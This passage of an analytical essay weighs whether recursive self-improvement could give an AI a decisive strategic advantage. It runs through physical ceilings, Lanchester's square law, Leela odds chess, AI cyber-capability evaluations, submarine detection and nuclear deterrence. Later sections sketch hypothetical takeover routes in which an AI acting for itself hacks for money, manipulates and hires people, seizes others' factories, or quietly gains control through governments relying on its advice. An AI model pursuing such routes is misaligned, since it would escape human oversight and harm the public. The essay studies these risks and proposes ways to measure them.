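Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. When AI does the research, *L* is the number of chips times *A*, so *A* appears twice and its combined exponent is 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the same condition as whether doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality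 of the algorithms. Estimates from past research fall on both sides of that threshold, with a good chance that quality at least doubles.

Mathematically, growth can become infinite in finite time if computers do their own research. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example in 1985. If such computers take two years to double their speed, the faster computers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months. By the end of four years, they would have doubled their speed infinitely many times.

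Ord shows that this result depends entirely on the cycles becoming arbitrarily short. Suppose no cycle can take less than a month, because someone has to train and test each new system. The first five doublings still take less than four years. After that, the speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 every year. This is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, so the speed never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord expects the curve to flatten later as the systems approach a ceiling. If there is room for 13 orders of magnitude of growth, or about 43 doublings, monthly doubling would use up what remained after the first five in just over three years.

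A minimum cycle time seems almost certain to exist, but nobody knows how long it is. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions, though Ord thinks these run out of improvements quickly. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. His argument is little reassurance about safety, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no runaway growth, society would have one year to adjust to progress that would otherwise have taken a decade.

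### Measuring substitution and doubling times

Kording says that everything in his model depends on how easily physical and intelligence outputs can replace each other, and that people could measure this but don't. The most direct way would be for a company with many similar plants or laboratories to give some of them much more AI, some more machines, some both and some neither, and compare their output.

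The increases would have to be large. With *a* = 0.5, doubling intelligence raises output by 33% if *r* = −1 and by 41% if *r* = −0.1, a difference that ordinary variation between plants could easily hide. A tenfold increase multiplies output by 1.8 in the first case and by 3 in the second. The experiment should also run long enough for managers to reorganise the work, since people find more ways to substitute one input for another over time. Benjamin Jones suggests doing something similar with AI benchmarks, by varying how well each step of a research project goes and measuring how much the final result changes.

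Growth in *P* is easier to track. The stock of robots has been doubling about every six years, and energy agencies already count new power stations. Once AI can control robots as well as people control their hands, Binder's simulations imply that electricity generation should double within about four years and then again within two. If doubling took ten years despite plenty of money and willing governments, something in the supply chain would be scarcer than his tables show. Engineers could test his solar film without waiting for better AI by laying a hectare of it, recording how much energy went into making it, and checking whether it still works a year later.

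For AI research, Ord proposes that leading companies report how long each generation of their systems takes to build. If that time kept falling from months to weeks to days, growth could stay faster than exponential for a long time. If it stayed at three months while the models kept improving, growth would already have become a fast exponential.

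## What the limits do to an AI system's strategic advantage

If AI research or robot factories begin to double their output within months, whoever starts first could get far ahead of everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system acting for itself.

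Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what everyone else has. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because whoever dominates it might also have to withstand every later attack. An AI system that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage, so a catastrophe remains possible even if physical limits rule out domination.

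### Better results and bigger leads

A strategic advantage is a lead over a rival, and it can be much larger or smaller than the payoff of the intelligence that produced it. If two trading firms read the same announcement, the one that reacts a microsecond sooner may take the whole trade. But if AI doubles the output of a country's ten weapons factories, a rival with 100 ordinary factories still makes five times as many weapons.

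A ceiling can affect a lead through delay, levelling or redirection.

Delay helps whoever is behind, because a leader who has to wait for tests, mines and construction gives its rivals time to copy the technology, arm themselves or form an alliance. But they have to notice the danger and respond quickly enough. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into an advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. Rivals would see a country filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not see it using AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects.

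*Levelling* happens when every strong player reaches the same ceiling. If the leader is three months ahead and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the leader has 1.8 times as much as the follower. If self-improvement speeds growth up to tenfold a month, the same lead gives it 1,000 times as much, which illustrates why Ord thinks that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But once the leader hits a ceiling, the follower catches up within three months, and after that any advantage depends on resources. This assumes that the leader doesn't use those three months to stop the follower and that both have the same ceiling, though Ord notes that an intelligence explosion could stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it.

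*Redirection* means the leader shifts its effort to activities where greater intelligence can still improve results. An AI system that can't make a fighter jet turn more tightly might instead attack the software that schedules maintenance for enemy jets, or persuade a government not to fight.

### Outnumbered three to one

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much quality a force needs to make up for small numbers. In his model, every unit can fire at any enemy unit. If *A* units that each destroy enemies at rate *a* fight *B* units that each do so at rate *b*, the losses are

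d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

*aA*² and *bB*² therefore both shrink at the rate 2*abAB*, so the difference between them never changes. The side with the larger value wins, and the sides are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*², a result known as *Lanchester's square law*.

A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the quality per unit, because each of its units has three times as many enemies shooting at it and the force has three times as many enemies to destroy. If a physical limit caps its quality at twice the enemy's, it can overcome being outnumbered by at most √2 (about 1.4) to one. Near the break-even point, small differences in quality matter a lot. If 100 units with eight times the quality fight 300, all 100 are lost and 100 enemies survive. With ten times the quality, the smaller force wins and keeps 32 units.

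Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) used the square law in a report on AI and warfare for the RAND Corporation. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their main historical example, the German Me 262 of 1945, which was the first operational jet fighter. It was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51D, so three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to match it. The RAND team suggests that a ninefold advantage in lethality is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

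On those terms, 300 elite jets would lose to 950 simpler drones, about 300 of which would survive. The drones could also cost less in total. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. AI therefore also helps the side with more aircraft, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or flight training. Chinese military writers made a similar argument for drone swarms in March 2026, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. They added that this approach depends on cheap mass production and on getting the drones to the units that use them.

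The nine-to-one figure is weak evidence of a ceiling, since it comes from one aircraft and applies to opponents of similar sophistication. The American F-15 fighter has reportedly won more than 100 air battles without losing one, mostly against air forces with worse equipment and training. A superintelligence fighting unaided humans might do at least as well. Evidence for the square law is also thin. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical battles, complains that combat modellers know little about how fighting works and have been reluctant to test their models against experience. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) uses simulated campaigns to dispute the common assumption that cheap, expendable drones are effective everywhere.

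A more important weakness is that the law assumes both forces meet all at once. If the 300 units arrive in three groups of 100, one after another, the smaller force needs only three times the quality, because 3 × 100² is a third of 300². Good generals have long tried to divide the enemy this way, and a superintelligent one might gain far more by choosing where and when to fight than by improving each weapon. But well-advised opponents would try to keep their forces together.

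### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is a cleaner test of how much planning alone can make up for, because a strong program can start with fewer pieces than its opponent. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to play this way against people online. They estimate that at the start of a game, a knight is worth about 3 pawns, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8.

The results come from three of the Leela Chess Zero project's own reports. *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) covers a match the program played without a knight, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers games it played without a rook, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers games in which it gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight.

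| Missing from Leela's side | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, from strong amateurs to an international master | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
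| Queen, for the human's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to beat Leela overall in the queen-for-knight challenge, in which masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. Losing a queen for a knight is normally a reason to resign at once.

Extra time helped people a lot. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the three-minute games but only 2321 in the long ones. A gap of about 600 points between two players corresponds to odds of about 30 to one. Faster and slower games normally differ by about 500 points, so the handicap seems to have made extra time even more helpful, although the opponents in the two sets of games were very different. Leela moved at blitz speed in both. The project estimates that in long games an international master (rated about 2400) with an extra rook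 would score 50%, as would a strong grandmaster with an extra knight. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), an earlier report by Leela Chess Zero, put the program's rating without a queen between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit.

Leela wins these games by making them hard for the opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains on his website that in such games finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to create chances. In the long games, players with an extra rook beat Leela only when they played at 97% accuracy or better, as measured by another chess program. Some players lost with 90–92%.

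Leela has also kept getting better at overcoming handicaps. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early report, put its strength without a queen at about 1800 on Lichess's rating scale in moderately fast games. By December 2025, people needed to be close to international master strength to break even against it in blitz. The two figures use different scales and speeds, but the improvement is large. So a program that is already close to perfect in ordinary chess can still have a lot to learn about exploiting other players' mistakes.

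However, the organisers in Jerusalem had to prevent cheating, because a player with an extra rook who secretly consulted an ordinary chess program would win nearly every game. Superior skill makes up for missing material only while opponents can't get similar advice, and a rival with last year's AI would probably make very good use of a material advantage. Real conflicts also differ from chess in ways that could help either side. Armies can replace their losses or refuse to fight, but they also have incomplete information.

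### Software security

An AI system looking for an activity with few physical limits would probably find software security the most attractive. Nobody has to manufacture or ship anything, tests take seconds, and a program that works once can run on millions of computers.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in June and reached a mixed verdict. It assessed finding software flaws separately from exploiting known ones. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

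It is much less clear how much better the model is than its predecessors at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages here are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

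In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute also called the model a step up. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Stronger models have come out since.

These results suggest that the payoff of greater intelligence in security is limited, although the limit isn't physical. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and once defenders have fixed all the exploitable ones, a more intelligent attacker has nothing left to find. Curl may be closer to that point than most software. The RAND team expects AI to help defenders because it could remove flaws before a program's release, but it warns that the AI systems guarding a network would become targets. Many hospitals and factories also run old software that nobody updates, and an attacker can still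 deceive the people who use a flawless program.

The value of a few months' lead depends on what an attacker does with it. Stealing data or shutting down a power grid could take only hours. Domination requires keeping control after the owners of the attacked systems notice, when they can disconnect machines, restore backups and get help from other AI companies. An attacker who had used the lead to acquire computers, money and allies would be much harder to dislodge.

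### Finding submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are a good test case for how physics and numbers limit what intelligence can do. They are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why better software can't simply extract a submarine from the noise. If a detection program is too sensitive, false alarms swamp its operators, and if it isn't sensitive enough, it misses the submarine. Suppose a network of sensors checks a million patches of sea an hour for ten submarines, each with a signal four times as strong as the typical fluctuation in the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

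| False alarms allowed | False alarms an hour | Submarines detected per check, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 checks | 100 | 6 |
| 1 in a million checks | 1 | 2 |

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that there is a best possible test for a known signal in known noise, so even a superintelligence couldn't improve on these numbers with the same readings. It could do better than people when nobody knows the signal or the noise exactly, as is usual at sea. A navy can also raise the limit by listening for longer or using larger arrays of sensors. In theory, listening four times as long doubles the strength of the signal relative to the noise, but Stefanick notes that sound travels through the ocean too irregularly for this to work indefinitely.

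The search is even harder if the target moves. A ship that can search an area completely in ten days is certain to find a stationary target it can detect. If the target is moving, a random search finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/10) after *t* days, which is 63% after ten days and 95% after thirty. Twice as many ships would halve these times, but the United States' fleet of nuclear-powered attack submarines shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

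Stefanick concludes that submarines will probably remain able to retaliate for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because the same sensors work better for protecting submarines near home than for hunting them in distant waters. Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. Of the technologies he examined, only AI analysis of underwater sound can improve detection, and he expects gradual progress rather than a revolution. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound will travel as the seas warm and found that detection ranges would shrink in most areas, so submarines may become harder to find.

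Other researchers expect AI to matter more. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, thinks submarines will no longer be able to move unseen, and Chinese researchers have described an AI system that could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post. Asia Times reports the objection that this would require many connected layers of sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the 5% figure is right, it is not low enough for a first strike. If each of ten submarines has an independent 5% chance of escaping, there is a 40% chance that at least one escapes, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

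### Nuclear deterrence and the cost of getting round it

To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would also have to destroy its missile silos and mobile launchers, cut its leaders off from their forces or shoot down any missiles that survived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would help with all of this. Searching satellite images for missile trucks, for example, is the kind of problem AI is good at. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, nets over the roads and faster trucks, none of which requires equally advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hacking the most uncertain route, because nuclear command networks have many backups, an attacker can't test an attack on the real ones, and British submarines carry sealed instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed.

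The RAND team adds that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard. That alone doesn't stop AI from doing it well, since planning delivery routes is also NP-hard and programs do it almost perfectly. The team argues more persuasively that AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, and that an opponent can use AI to flood the system with convincing fakes.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best opposing case. He argues that cost, not physics, has protected nuclear arsenals, and that AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford huge numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors. Missile defence is hopeless against a determined rival if an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, but it becomes good value if interceptors cost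 $100,000.

Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller effect. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold saving looks difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up between half and 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. He replies that the price of bought-in parts also includes a lot of thinking. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a fair point, but part of the difference pays for physical testing.

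Pimpale and Stefanick also disagree about what satellites can detect. Pimpale relies on radar that detects the wake of a moving submarine and on lasers that reach 200 metres down in clear weather. Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect a wake, but says there is no available evidence that it can reliably track submarines that stay deep and move slowly.

Most of this debate is about states, which have cities to lose. An AI system acting for itself might not care about cities, but it would need power stations and chip factories until its own machines could replace them. It might also never threaten anyone openly. If governments came to depend on its advice, it could gain a lot of control without giving anyone a reason to retaliate, and nuclear weapons would not prevent that.

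### Whether a few activities are enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough, and they add in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that even small advantages can compound extremely quickly. The best reason to take this seriously is that success in one activity can provide the resources for another. An AI system that is unbeatable at hacking can steal money and secrets, then use the money to hire people and the secrets to influence them. It doesn't need its own factories if it can control someone else's. It can also choose where to compete, while defenders have to protect everything.

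The opposing view is that each of these steps depends on something other people control. Banks can freeze accounts, power companies can cut off a data centre, and workers can refuse orders. If Reed is right that AI learns most skills by being used, it also needs people to keep giving it work. Countries with more wealth and better technology have often failed to make others obey them. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it do much against its will. The United States also lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan, against opponents without nuclear weapons.

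These examples show that a weaker side can hold out when it knows it has an enemy. They are much weaker evidence about an AI system that people trust, or one that works inside the banks and power companies. The argument that an AI system depends on people should also weaken over time, since every robot factory that runs without people removes one way for them to withhold their help. A few activities where greater intelligence can still improve results a lot seem enough for an AI system to do terrible damage quickly, but probably not enough for it to dominate the world quickly unless many people cooperate, knowingly or not.

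### Playing at odds

Military planners could measure the value of superior planning the way the chess players do. In a series of war games, each new generation of AI would command a smaller force against experienced officers advised by the previous generation. The organisers would record how badly outnumbered the new system could be and still win half the games. If that ratio rose from 1.4:1 to 3:1 and then 10:1, superior planning could overcome most differences in resources, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much stronger case. If it stayed near 1.4:1 while the models kept improving at everything else, the larger force would win most wars between sides with similar AI. The games would need realistic delays and hidden information, and their combat rules should first reproduce the results of real battles.

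In software security, researchers could give each new model the same budget to search programs that its predecessor had already searched and people had then repaired. If serious flaws kept turning up, attackers would still have much to gain from better models. If most programs came to resemble curl, a lead in AI would be worth less and less there. Organisations could also test how long an intrusion lasts by letting defenders with AI that is six months older try to remove it. A lead would matter far less if it gave attackers access for an afternoon rather than a year.

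Navies already test detection against their own submarines, but they keep the results secret. Outsiders may still be able to infer something from governments' choices. According to Stefanick, the United States keeps a larger share of its nuclear warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and building new missile submarines is its navy's top priority. If the United States began moving warheads back to land without another obvious reason, that would suggest the ocean was becoming easier to search.
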